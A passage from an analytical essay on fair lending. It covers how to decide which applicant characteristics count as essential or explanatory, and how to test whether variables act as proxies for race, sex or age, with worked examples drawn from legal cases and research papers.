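If late payments are the explanatory attribute, the average approval rate is 85 percent for people with none and 35 percent for people with some. The explained gap is (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.85 + (0.20 − 0.50) × 0.35, or 15 points. Late payments don't explain the other 10 points, because the approval rate for minority applicants is 10 points lower than for majority applicants with the same kind of record. If district is the explanatory attribute, the explained gap is (0.90 − 0.40) × 0.85 + (0.10 − 0.60) × 0.35, or 25 points. That is the whole gap, so a lender that relied on district would have nothing to correct.

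The formula therefore needs a separate rule for which attributes qualify. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) offers one, with the example of women whom a lender refuses because they repaid earlier loans late. Under this rule, late repayment explains the refusals if most of the women concerned repaid late and late repayment is informative about refusal. The rule is too weak because the district also satisfies it, since most of the minority applicants live in the south and the lender refuses most people there. Any characteristic is informative about refusals once a lender uses it to refuse people. The second condition would be more useful if it required the characteristic to be informative about repayment.

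*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) notes proposals for legal or subject experts to select explanatory attributes, or for courts to do so case by case. The paper itself uses an arbitrary selection because no such experts were available.

An explanatory attribute justifies a gap between groups, while an essential attribute determines whether two people are comparable. An analyst who accepts a characteristic in one role can hardly reject it in the other. If late payments justify a lower approval rate for the minority, an applicant who paid late and one who paid on time are not similar for the purpose of the loan.

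### How lenders make lists of variables

In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues investigated what American lenders do in practice. They approached more than 100 practitioners and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations. Eleven were engineers, ten worked for third parties such as vendors, seven were lawyers and seven were current or former regulators.

Interviewees described a two-stage review. Staff first read through the variables, remove protected attributes and obvious proxies, and ask whether each remaining variable is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". They then look for variables that correlate highly with a protected attribute. One former regulator said that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need further analysis, and models may not use red ones.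 Disputed attributes correspond roughly to the yellow list. Only one interviewee described these lists, so it is hard to know how many lenders use them.

Judging by intuition favours whatever the industry already uses. A lawyer at one bank said the bank saw little value in statistical testing when a model's inputs were ordinary credit data or the usual questions on an application form. In effect, the bank had added common use as a sixth ground. But ordinary credit data include payday loans that are recorded only when borrowers fail to repay them, and a reviewer who relies on custom will miss this problem.

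Several interviewees said that the people who build models cannot see applicants' race or ethnicity, in case they use it. A separate fair lending team runs the tests, and one engineer said that builders were told to change a model but not what the tests had found. The yellow list requires knowing both what a variable measures, which the builders know, and whom it affects, which the testers know.

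If the fair lending team finds a model with smaller disparities, the business side still decides whether to adopt it, and an executive may reject the team's advice and accept the legal risk. Some firms tolerate almost no loss of accuracy. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 instead of 0.50 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The same person complained that firms let models deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining them for ordinary reasons. A yellow variable that adds a little accuracy therefore has a good chance of staying in the model.

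The sample includes nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and the interviewees may have described their own work favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. However, lenders review individual variables mainly to avoid disparate treatment, which remains unlawful, so this review has probably changed less than the testing of outcomes.

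### A published set of essential features

Researchers who test fairness also need a list of essential attributes. A model might approve men mainly for their credit scores and women mainly for their employment history, so that two similar applicants get the same decision for different reasons. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) presents a method for detecting this, called counterfactual explanation consistency. The method starts with a set of "financial features", which serve as the essential attributes. These features reflect creditworthiness, are legally permissible and are not strong proxies for a protected attribute. They typically include income, credit score, employment length and liquid assets, and exclude home address and educational institution.

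The paper applies the criteria to German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 past borrowers, with sex as the protected attribute. The financial set contains the loan's amount and duration, the instalment rate, time at the present residence, age, the number of existing loans and the number of dependents. For US mortgage applications from 2024, with race as the protected attribute, the set contains the applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, the loan's size and length, the property's value and the loan as a share of that value. It excludes census tract, county and ethnicity.

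The German set is odd because it includes age, a protected attribute in US lending that lenders may score only under the conditions in Regulation B. Treating age as essential means that a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old with identical finances count as dissimilar, so a lender could treat them quite differently and still pass a test of individual fairness. The set also omits savings, employment length and past repayment, all of which German Credit records. The seven chosen features are the dataset's seven numerical columns, so they may have been chosen partly for convenience.

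The method pairs each applicant with a member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the closest financial features. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each input contributed to each person's score. This technique adds up the model's response as the inputs move from an average applicant's values to the person's own. After scaling each list of contributions to length 1, the method takes half the distance between the two lists. The result is 0 if the model gave the inputs the same relative weight for both people and 1 if the contributions point in opposite directions. For example, if credit score and income contribute 0.8 and 0.6 for one applicant and 0.6 and 0.8 for the other, the result is about 0.14.

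On German Credit, an ordinary model and five models built to equalise outcomes averaged between 0.54 and 0.56. Between 68 and 92 percent of applicants received the same decision as their match but for different reasons. When Popoola and Sheppard trained a model to penalise these differences in reasons, the average fell to 0.21 and the share of such applicants to 17 percent. The chance that the model would rank a random good borrower above a random bad one fell from about 74 to 69 percent. On the mortgage data, the other models averaged 0.36 to 0.40, while the new model averaged 0.16 in the paper's results table but 0.26 in its text.

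These results show that equal outcomes do not guarantee equal reasons, but the averages are a poor measure of discrimination. The German Credit pairs are not matched on savings, so a woman with savings may be paired with a man who has none, and the reasons for the two decisions would then differ even under a neutral model. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences within pairs can raise the result and that the choice of financial features is partly subjective. Even on artificial data in which only financial features determined the outcome, the ordinary model averaged 0.29.

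Another problem with the mortgage data is that they record whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. If a lender refused a Black applicant whom it would have approved had he been white, the method would look for his match among the white applicants the lender also refused.

### Couples and the Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A co-founder of Apple said he too had received a much better offer than his wife, although they shared their accounts and assets. Both men treated household finances as the essential attribute. On that view, the spouses were at distance zero, so the difference in limits had to be unfair.

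Goldman Sachs compared applicants by their individual credit records. The New York regulator found that, in couples who complained, the two spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Someone who only uses a partner's card may also build a weaker credit history than the partner who holds the account.

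The regulator reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It reported no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. For every person who had complained to the regulator, the bank could point to reasons such as credit score, income, debt or missed payments. The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. (The $89 million that the CFPB later ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay, which Fortune's *Apple and Goldman Sachs fined 89 million over Apple Card missteps* (2024) reported, concerned disputed charges and payment plans, not sex discrimination.)

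The findings are good evidence that the bank applied its own standard consistently, but they cannot show that the standard was right, because comparing applicants with "equivalent credit characteristics" presupposes that individual records are what matters. The report doesn't list the characteristics that the regression held constant. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, wives will have thinner credit files, and controlling for those files will make their lower limits look justified.

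The case for using individual records is still strong. Before ECOA, lenders often made women provide a male co-signer, and judging a married woman on her own record lets her borrow without her husband. A bank that gave both spouses the higher of their two limits would also favour married applicants over single ones, even though marital status is a protected attribute.

But Goldman Sachs's application form asked for all sources of income, including a spouse's, so the bank considered household income alongside individual credit history. Within days of the complaints, it reviewed the files and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The publicity may explain that, but the bank evidently did not consider the original gaps necessary to control its risk.

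### A sorting for one loan

The table below sorts characteristics for a decision to approve or refuse an unsecured personal loan, with default within 24 months as the target. An essential characteristic must predict default, belong to the applicant, and either be measured equally well for everyone or have measurement faults that the lender can repair. The case for a characteristic is stronger if it causally affects default or is within the applicant's control, but neither is required, because a strict causal test would exclude payment history and a test of control would exclude income. Characteristics that have a plausible claim but don't meet all the requirements are disputed. The entries are judgements that a lender should check against its own data, and the lender should also test how much even an essential characteristic reveals about group membership.

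| Characteristic | Predicts default | Helps cause repayment | Applicant controls it | Measured equally well | Applicant's own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | yes | partly | mostly; irregular earnings are harder to verify | yes | essential |
| Debt-to-income ratio | yes | yes | partly | mostly; some debts go unreported | yes | essential |
| Payment history | yes | only indirectly | mostly | no, but bank account records can fill gaps | yes | essential once repaired |
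| Length of credit history | yes | no | only by waiting | no; a short file has many possible causes | yes | disputed |
| Partner's income | probably | yes, if the applicant can draw on it | no | depends on what the form asks | shared | disputed |
| School attended | sometimes | perhaps, through earnings | no longer | uncertain | partly | disputed |
| Postcode | often | hardly | partly | yes | no; it predicts through the neighbours | disputed |
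| Purchases of Apple devices | no, in Goldman Sachs's trial | no | yes | no; many people buy other brands | yes | leave out |

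## Measuring how much a characteristic reveals about group membership

Any characteristic a lender keeps may reveal something about race, sex or age, so the analyst has to test the essential characteristics as well as the disputed ones. The tests depend on distinguishing proxy capacity (what a characteristic could reveal) from proxy use (how much the model relies on it). Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that ordinary speech blurs the two. Calling postcode a proxy for race in lending may mean only that the two are associated, while saying that a scoring model uses postcode as a proxy means that postcode changes people's scores.

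Proxy discrimination requires a characteristic that has both a high capacity to reveal group membership and a large effect on the score. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's district, which correctly identifies race for 95 percent of them, and the size of the loan they want, which reveals nothing about race. Changing the district moves a score by at most 1 point, and changing the loan size moves it by up to 60. Neither characteristic meets both conditions, but the district would if changing it could move scores by 60 points.

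Even capacity and use together may not be enough to make a characteristic a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle cell allele. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia would depend on it, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race because it relates much more directly to the disease.

In a linear model, the coefficient shows how much the model uses an input. With other models, the analyst can change one input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the score moves. This can mislead when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose a model adds 10 points for living in the north and deducts 10 for using a northern branch, and everyone in the north uses a northern branch. Changing the district alone moves the score by 10 points, although living in the north makes no difference to anyone's actual score. If the model scored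 only the branch, changing the district alone would not move the score, although living in the north would still affect it through the branch. Tschantz calls the effect of changing one input alone influence and contrasts it with the total effect, in which the other inputs change along with the proxy. The total effect is closer to what happens to real applicants, but to measure it the analyst has to know which inputs depend on which.

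### The inextricable link in EU law

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain part of the EU law on direct discrimination in terms of capacity and use. The EU's Court of Justice treats some neutral-sounding criteria as if they were the protected attribute, because they are "inextricably linked" to it. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court held that an employer who turned down a job applicant because she was pregnant had discriminated on grounds of sex, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. EU law almost never allows direct discrimination to be justified, so a lender could not defend such a criterion by showing that it predicts default.

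It is less clear how close the link must be. Under the UK test of exact correspondence, everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. The pension-age example comes from *James v Eastleigh* (1990), in which a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 were disadvantaged, and it didn't matter that the rule didn't affect other men.

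The EU court has been less strict about how closely a characteristic must match a protected group. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs probably would be, since some religions require them. The match was not exact, because some people wear large signs for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case involving a Danish finance company, the Court refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

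Weerts and colleagues infer that courts require a deterministic relationship between the criterion and the protected attribute, not just a statistical one. Courts usually ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues concede that no court has explicitly said so and that the case law is sometimes inconsistent. If they are right, postcode is not inextricably linked to race, because people of any race can live at a given address, and a lender can still try to justify using it. Marital status is riskier to use. They argue that in a country that bars same-sex couples from marrying, a model that uses marital status to score applicants discriminates directly by sexual orientation.

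The claimant must also show that the criterion was used, meaning that it significantly influenced the worse treatment, even if it was not the main cause. A maternity payment in an applicant's bank records can reveal her group membership, but it does not meet this requirement if it never affects her score.

### What averages miss

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and bank records show a maternity payment for 40 of the women and for nobody else. An analyst could measure how much this characteristic reveals about an applicant's sex in several standard ways.

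Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Here it is 0.14. Mutual information measures how much knowing the characteristic reduces uncertainty about the group, which here is 0.02 bits out of a possible 1. The analyst could also train a classifier to guess each applicant's sex from the characteristic and calculate its AUC, the chance that it gives a random woman a higher probability of being female than it gives a random man. Random guessing would score 0.5, and this classifier would score 0.52.

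Every applicant with a maternity payment is a woman, yet the characteristic looks harmless on all three measures. They are low because they average over everyone, and the absence of a payment reveals nothing useful about the other 1,960 people. Averaging is right for measuring how far the characteristic widens the overall gap between men and women. Deducting 30 points for a maternity payment would lower the average woman's score by only 1.2 points. But that small average effect would be a poor defence against a claim by one of the 40 women who lost the full 30 points.

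Real data show the same pattern. Weerts and colleagues examined the Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder was only 0.271, though this was the highest figure for any characteristic they tested against sex or race. Yet all but one of the 19,716 husbands were male, and all but three of the 2,331 wives were female. The mutual information was low because it averages over all the categories, including mixed ones such as "not in family", which contained 5,870 women and 6,713 men.

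The result also depends on whose records the analyst uses. Tschantz imagines a characteristic that has no correlation with a protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A lender should therefore measure how much a characteristic reveals about group membership among its own applicants, and repeat the test when it enters a new market.

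### Looking for the most revealing region

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test that finds the most revealing part of a characteristic instead of averaging over all of it. The paper also describes a way to alter a flagged characteristic rather than delete it. Sharma works for Upstart, the online lender whose use of educational data drew objections from senators. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

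A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of whom belong to one ethnic group. Many members of the group arrived in the country at about the same time, so their credit histories are about the same length. The analyst sorts the applicants by length of history and divides them into ten regions of 1,000. The fifth region contains 911 members of the group, and each of the other nine contains 121.

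The analyst takes the highest share, 91.1 percent, and compares it with a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the analyst requires. When a fifth of applicants belong to the group, the odds that a random applicant is a member are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If B is 19, the odds within a region must be 19 times as high, or 4.75. This is equivalent to a share of 4.75 / 5.75, so T is 0.826. The group's share in the fifth region exceeds T, so the test flags length of history as a proxy for the group.

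A simpler rule would flag any region in which 95 percent of applicants belong to the group. The table shows why Sharma rejects it.

| Group's share of applicants | Threshold T when B is 19 | Evidence needed to reach a fixed 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 37 percent | about 614 |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 76 |
| 50 percent | 95 percent | 19 |
| 80 percent | 99 percent | 4.75 |

With a fixed threshold, a characteristic needs about 32 times as much evidence to count as a proxy for a group of 3 percent as for a group of half the population, so small minorities would get the least protection. Holding B constant removes this difference, but the test can then flag values that many non-members share. In the Adult dataset, where Asian and Pacific Islander people make up 3.1 percent of the records, T is about 38 percent. The test therefore flags Japan as a native country, although only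 53 of the 92 people born there (58 percent) belong to the group.

Sharma compared the test with the usual measures on artificial data for 10,000 people, a fifth of whom belonged to the group. One characteristic rose steadily with the chance of membership. Another, the "local pocket", concentrated the group in one region near the middle, like the length of history in the example above. A third was a yes-or-no characteristic that only 1 percent of people had. The table gives average results when Sharma set the strength of evidence in the most revealing region to 40.

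| Characteristic | Highest share found by the test | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.263 |
| Local pocket | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.126 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.012 |

The test gives similar results for all three characteristics and flags each of them, while correlation and AUC almost completely miss the local jump in the group's share. Correlation measures how closely a relationship follows a straight line, and here the share rises sharply and then falls back.

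The comparison slightly understates how well classifiers can do, though. For numerical characteristics, Sharma calculated the AUC by ranking people on the raw value, which can detect only a general rise or fall. A decision tree could learn where the pocket begins and ends, and would reach an AUC of about 0.72. Mutual information also detects the pocket to some extent. The rare value is better evidence for the new test, because even a flexible classifier can't score well on a characteristic that reveals nothing about 99 percent of people.

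### Setting the strength of evidence

The analyst has to make two choices in this test, and a lender could use either to get the answer it wants. One is the size of the regions. Regions that are too large mix a small cluster of group members with many other people, and if the regions are too small, some will contain only group members by chance. For example, splitting the 10,000 applicants into 2,500 regions of four would produce about four regions made up entirely of group members, even if the characteristic were unrelated to the group. Sharma recommends using a cautious lower estimate of the share of group members in each region, and left categories with fewer than 30 people out of the Adult results.

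Because of this caution, the test will tend to miss borderline proxies. When Sharma built the local pocket to sit exactly at the threshold, with a strength of 19, the average share was 0.78, below the required 0.826.

The other choice is B, which Sharma leaves to the lender. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators had given "no metrics" for testing discrimination. In a dataset on Californians' incomes, Sharma used a B of 3 and found that education was a proxy for the census category "some other race". At least 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to this category, just above the threshold of 28 percent. With a B of 19, the threshold would have been about 72 percent and education would have passed easily.

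Sharma suggests basing B on characteristics, such as credit scores, that people already accept even though they differ between groups. This gives the lender a reference point, but it also builds current practice into the test. If a lender's accepted characteristics reveal a lot about group membership, the lender would end up with a high B and flag few others. It would be safer to fix B before seeing any results and to record the reason for the choice.

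### Proxies made of several characteristics

Testing characteristics one at a time has a more basic weakness. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, half of them in a protected group, and records each applicant's phone plan and how they applied.

| Phone plan | Applied | Applicants | In the protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | online | 100 | 100 |
| Monthly | at a branch | 100 | 0 |
| Prepaid | online | 100 | 0 |
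| Prepaid | at a branch | 100 | 100 |

Half of the 200 applicants with a monthly plan belong to the group, as do half of the 200 with a prepaid plan, half of the 200 who applied online and half of the 200 who went to a branch. Plan type and application channel each have a correlation of zero with group membership, and the highest share in Sharma's test is 50 percent, the same as among all applicants, even though the two characteristics together identify every applicant's group.

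Even a simple scorecard can turn this into unequal treatment. If a monthly plan and an online application each earn 10 points and the cutoff is 10, the lender accepts everyone outside the group but only half of its members. The other half, who have a prepaid plan and applied at a branch, score zero. A lender using a decision tree could refuse every member.

Real combinations are rarely so neat, but they do occur. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that used to admit only boys. Anyone who left before the first girls arrived is male, so the school's name and the year of graduation can together identify a graduate's sex, though neither does alone. An analyst who thinks of this can create a new characteristic, "attended a single-sex school", and test it directly, but such combinations are hard to think of.

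Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A model with 40 characteristics has 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, testing the pairs alone will produce about 39 false alarms. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs together. It should be at least as flexible as the lender's own model, since a linear classifier would find nothing in the phone example. The analyst can then apply Sharma's method by sorting new applicants by their predicted chance of membership and checking what share of those at the top actually belong to the group. This would catch small sets of applicants whose membership is predictable but who have little effect on the classifier's average performance.

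A high result doesn't prove that the lender's model uses the combination. Sharma notes that, where creditworthiness differs between groups, the characteristics needed to predict it will probably also reveal the group. The analyst therefore also has to measure how much the model uses the combination, which is harder than for a single characteristic because several inputs have to change together.

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) start from a single decision. They look for a minimal set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision regardless of the others, then check whether all real people with those characteristics belong to one group. In their example, which draws on the German Credit data, a model approves a man partly because he is single and wants a car loan. Sex isn't part of the explanation,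 but the explanation can apply only to men because the data contain no single women who wanted car loans. With 1,000 borrowers in the dataset, the missing combination could easily be an accident of sampling or record-keeping, so a lender should confirm such a pattern in a larger sample before treating it as a proxy.

### When the lender does not know applicants' race

All these tests require data on group membership, which US lenders outside the mortgage market usually have to impute. Eight of the practitioners Black and colleagues interviewed described Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) as the standard method. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how it works.

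The auditor first looks up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names. For example, 73 percent of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white, so that is the starting probability for any Smith. The auditor then finds the applicant's census block group, a small neighbourhood area, or uses the ZIP code if the address is imprecise. Finally, the auditor multiplies the probability of each race by the share of that race's national adult population who live in the area, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

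Suppose 70 percent of people with a certain surname are white and 30 percent are Black. An applicant with this surname lives in a block group that is home to 5 of every million white adults in the country and 30 of every million Black adults. Multiplying each group's surname share by its block group rate gives 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for white and 0.3 × 30 = 9 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 9 / (3.5 + 9), or 72 percent.

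This calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that Greengard and Gelman have analysed the bias this assumption causes and proposed using voter files, which record surnames and locations together. The calculation also drops people whose names are not on the list, about a tenth of the population.

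The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicants' race. The AUC was about 0.95 for Black applicants and 0.94 for Hispanic applicants, but only 0.68 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The CFPB used BISG's probabilities directly, but some auditors convert them into labels by counting anyone above 80 percent as a member of the group. On these data, that rule would have counted 8,314 Hispanic applicants when there were actually 11,073.

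### How imputed membership hides proxies

Errors in imputed group membership make proxies harder to detect. In Sharma's example, a group makes up half of all applicants, and the membership estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for everyone else. A region in which 95 percent of people are members should just reach the threshold for a B of 19. But its estimated share is only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86, so the characteristic passes. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to 0.86, the estimated share for a proxy exactly at the original threshold.

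The CFPB's results suggest that the problem can be much worse. The correlation between BISG probabilities and reported race was 0.70 for Black applicants, who made up 6.2 percent of the sample. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that 30 percent of people with a probability of 0.3 are Black, then the average probability must be about 0.52 for Black applicants and 0.03 for everyone else. With a B of 19, the threshold for this group is 56 percent. If a region were exactly 56 percent Black, BISG would estimate the share at only about 30 percent. This calculation is rough because the probabilities were somewhat too high overall, but a lender that applied the test without a correction would probably miss many real proxies.

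The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the characteristic being tested. They are related to location because BISG uses the applicant's address, so a test of ZIP code compares location with an estimate that already depends on it. Suppose a ZIP code's residents are half Black and half white, but nearly all of the lender's applicants from there are Black. The census figures will pull the applicants' estimated probabilities of being Black down towards the neighbourhood's average, and the ZIP code will seem to reveal less about race than it does.

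To measure how much location reveals about race, a lender needs a sample of applicants whose race it knows. Mortgage files are the obvious source, but mortgage applicants may differ from people who apply for other loans. In 2010, 7 percent of US mortgage applicants were Hispanic, compared with 14 percent of all adults.

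## Deciding whether a revealing characteristic may still count as essential

Almost every characteristic that helps predict default is unevenly spread between groups, so a lender that excluded every characteristic with some proxy capacity would have almost none left to use in scoring. In a national sample of American credit records from 2003, on a scale that put the middle borrower at 50, scores averaged 54 for white borrowers and 26 for Black borrowers. They averaged about 32 for people under 30 and 68 for people aged 62 or over.

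Keeping every characteristic that predicts default is no better. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed that lenders accused of disparate impact could defend themselves by showing that their model predicted risk and that no input was a "substitute" for a protected attribute. The proposal did not define "substitute". Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, object that this defence could permit redlining whenever borrowers in minority neighbourhoods were, on average, slightly riskier than borrowers elsewhere. HUD dropped the provisions on algorithms from its final rule in 2020 (Gillis, *The Input Fallacy*).

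### A prison's height rule

Bartlett and colleagues propose a stricter rule, the Input Accountability Test, which they derive from the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. A prison refused to hire guards below a minimum height and weight, which excluded many more women than men. It argued that guards need strength and that bigger people tend to be stronger. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but the prison had no evidence linking its minimums to the strength the job needed, and it could have tested applicants' strength directly.

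To show what was wrong with the height rule, Bartlett and colleagues imagine six men and six women applying for a job that needs a strength of 60 out of 100. All the men are tall enough and none of the women are. The men's strengths are 100, 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40, and the women's are 70, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Height predicts strength in this group, since four of the six tall applicants are strong enough and only two of the six short ones are. But the two applicants who are strong enough and get rejected are both women, and the two who are not strong enough and get accepted are both men.

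A measurement of muscle mass might also misjudge four people. If it wrongly rejected one man and one woman and wrongly accepted one man and one woman, Bartlett and colleagues would let the prison use it. They would also allow a perfect strength exam, which would pass four men and two women, because the difference in the number passing comes entirely from strength.

The test has two steps. The analyst first fits an equation that predicts the characteristic from the target:

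height = a + b × strength + remainder

The remainder is the part of a person's height that strength doesn't explain. The analyst then checks whether the remainder differs between the groups:

remainder = c + d × female

The characteristic passes if d is zero, allowing for chance. Bartlett and colleagues would remove any characteristic that fails. The test uses the target to predict the characteristic, the reverse of a scoring model. When the characteristic is yes-or-no, such as being at least 5 feet 10 inches tall, the first step is a logistic regression, and the remainder is the actual result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

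They tried the method on 800 invented employees, 256 of them women. The men's strength averaged 68 and the women's 62, and women were shorter than men of the same strength. To be 80 percent sure that a recruit was strong enough, the prison set the minimum height at 5 feet 10 inches. Among 1,200 invented applicants, this rule excluded 93 percent of the women and 61 percent of the men. Those figures alone don't show that the rule is unfair, because the women were also weaker on average. But the rule fails the test, because among the employees the remainder was 35 percentage points lower for women than for men. A cutoff based on muscle mass left a difference of 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

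### The same test on a loan file

Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 majority borrowers, of whom 50 defaulted, and 1,000 minority borrowers, of whom 150 defaulted. The table shows how many people in each category had a late payment before borrowing, had attended a school whose graduates often default, or lived in the south of the city.

| Characteristic | Majority, repaid (950) | Majority, defaulted (50) | Minority, repaid (850) | Minority, defaulted (150) |
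|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier late payment | 95 | 30 | 85 | 90 |
| High-default school | 95 | 10 | 340 | 75 |
| Lives in the south | 95 | 5 | 680 | 120 |

Past late payments are more common among minority borrowers (17.5 percent) than among other borrowers (12.5 percent). But in both groups, 10 percent of the people who repaid had paid late before, as had 60 percent of the people who defaulted. Once the analyst knows who defaulted, group membership gives no further information about past late payments, so this characteristic can still count as essential despite the different overall rates.

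The school characteristic fails. A high-default school was attended by 41.5 percent of minority borrowers and 10.5 percent of majority borrowers, a gap of 31 points. These schools account for 42.5 percent of all defaulters and 24.2 percent of everyone who repaid. The minority default rate is 10 points higher, so default explains a tenth of this 18.3-point difference, or 1.8 points of the gap. The other 29.2 points are unrelated to who defaulted. Among borrowers who repaid, 40 percent of minority borrowers and 10 percent of majority borrowers had attended such a school.

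This test is a statistical version of the equal-measurement ground for calling a characteristic essential, because it requires that good borrowers from different groups look equally good in the file. It doesn't guarantee that the characteristic predicts equally well for everyone. In the table, 24 percent of majority borrowers with a late payment defaulted, compared with 51 percent of minority borrowers with one. A lender that used the combined figure of 40 percent for all of them would overstate the risk for majority borrowers and understate it for minority borrowers. When default rates differ between groups, any imperfect predictor that passes the test will have this fault.

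Gillis's more damaging complaint is that even traditional credit characteristics would probably fail, perhaps so that lenders could no longer set individual prices at all. Income shows why she may be right. Suppose borrowers who repay earn $10,000 a year more than those who default, and majority borrowers earn $15,000 more than minority borrowers. If the groups' default rates are again 10 points apart, default explains only $1,000 of the income gap. The other $14,000 stays in the remainder, so income fails even though few characteristics have a better claim to be essential.

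Default is a crude target. Most people repay, whether they could afford the loan easily or only just, so a record of who defaulted can't account for much of the variation in income. Bartlett and colleagues suggest replacing it with an estimate of creditworthiness based on economic theory or on borrowers' cash flow. In related work, they describe repayment as depending on income, debt, wealth, regular expenses and the cost of borrowing. Such a target would account for much more of the variation in income, but only because the analyst had already decided to include income in it. Gillis adds that nobody knows the true model of repayment. For example, research on very small loans in poor countries suggests that people default less when they repay in public, because their reputation is at stake, and Bartlett and colleagues' model leaves this out.

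I would therefore treat a failure against default alone as a reason to investigate, and not as proof that the characteristic is illegitimate.

### Errors in the target, the cutoff and the sample

The test also depends on the lender measuring the target correctly. In an earlier example, seasonal workers were as likely as wage earners to repay in the end, but 20 percent of them missed an early payment, against 10 percent of the wage earners. Suppose the lender records whether an applicant's bank balance runs low in spring, and this happens to exactly the people who miss an early payment. If the target is a missed early payment, the target explains the low balances perfectly and the characteristic passes. If the target is failing to repay in the end, both groups have the same default rate, so the whole 10-point gap in low balances stays in the remainder and the characteristic will fail in a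 large enough sample.

Bartlett and colleagues recommend testing the target itself against another measure. In their simulation, managers underrated the women, so the prison's performance scores were biased. After accounting for muscle mass, women's performance scores were about 9 points lower than men's. The second measure can be rough, as long as its errors don't favour either group.

In lending, they suggest cash-flow data as the second measure, and give the example of a loan officer who approves people in low-paid occupations only if they are well dressed. If dress does indicate reliability, those borrowers will seldom default. A model trained on them will then underestimate the risk of lending to people in those occupations, because the data doesn't include the officer's judgement of their clothes. Checking the model's inputs against cash flow could expose the mistake.

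A characteristic can pass and still do harm if the lender sets the cutoff too strictly, so the analyst has to examine the cutoff separately. If the prison required a strength of 80 when the job needed 60, it would turn away both of the qualified women and one of the four qualified men, even with a perfect exam. A lender that could profitably accept a 6 percent risk of default but refuses anyone above 2 percent may exclude many creditworthy minority applicants, even if its score is unbiased.

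The test result also depends on sample size. Courts usually treat a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time, and with enough data, almost any difference meets that standard. When Bartlett and colleagues repeated the muscle-mass test with 2 million employees, the measure failed over a difference of 0.13 percentage points, although they had built it to be unbiased. They calculated that the probability that it penalised a randomly chosen woman relative to a randomly chosen man was about 50 percent, no different from chance.

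The test is easier for small lenders to pass. With 100 borrowers in each group and equal default rates, a characteristic that marked 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other would pass at the 5 percent level. It would be fairer to decide in advance how large a remaining difference matters, and to report the difference with its margin of error.

### Where the predictive power comes from

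In a passage that Gillis quotes, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz write that a neutral practice is proxy discrimination only when its usefulness derives, "at least in part", from the disparate impact it produces. For a lender, a characteristic is therefore a proxy if it predicts default because of its link with a protected attribute.

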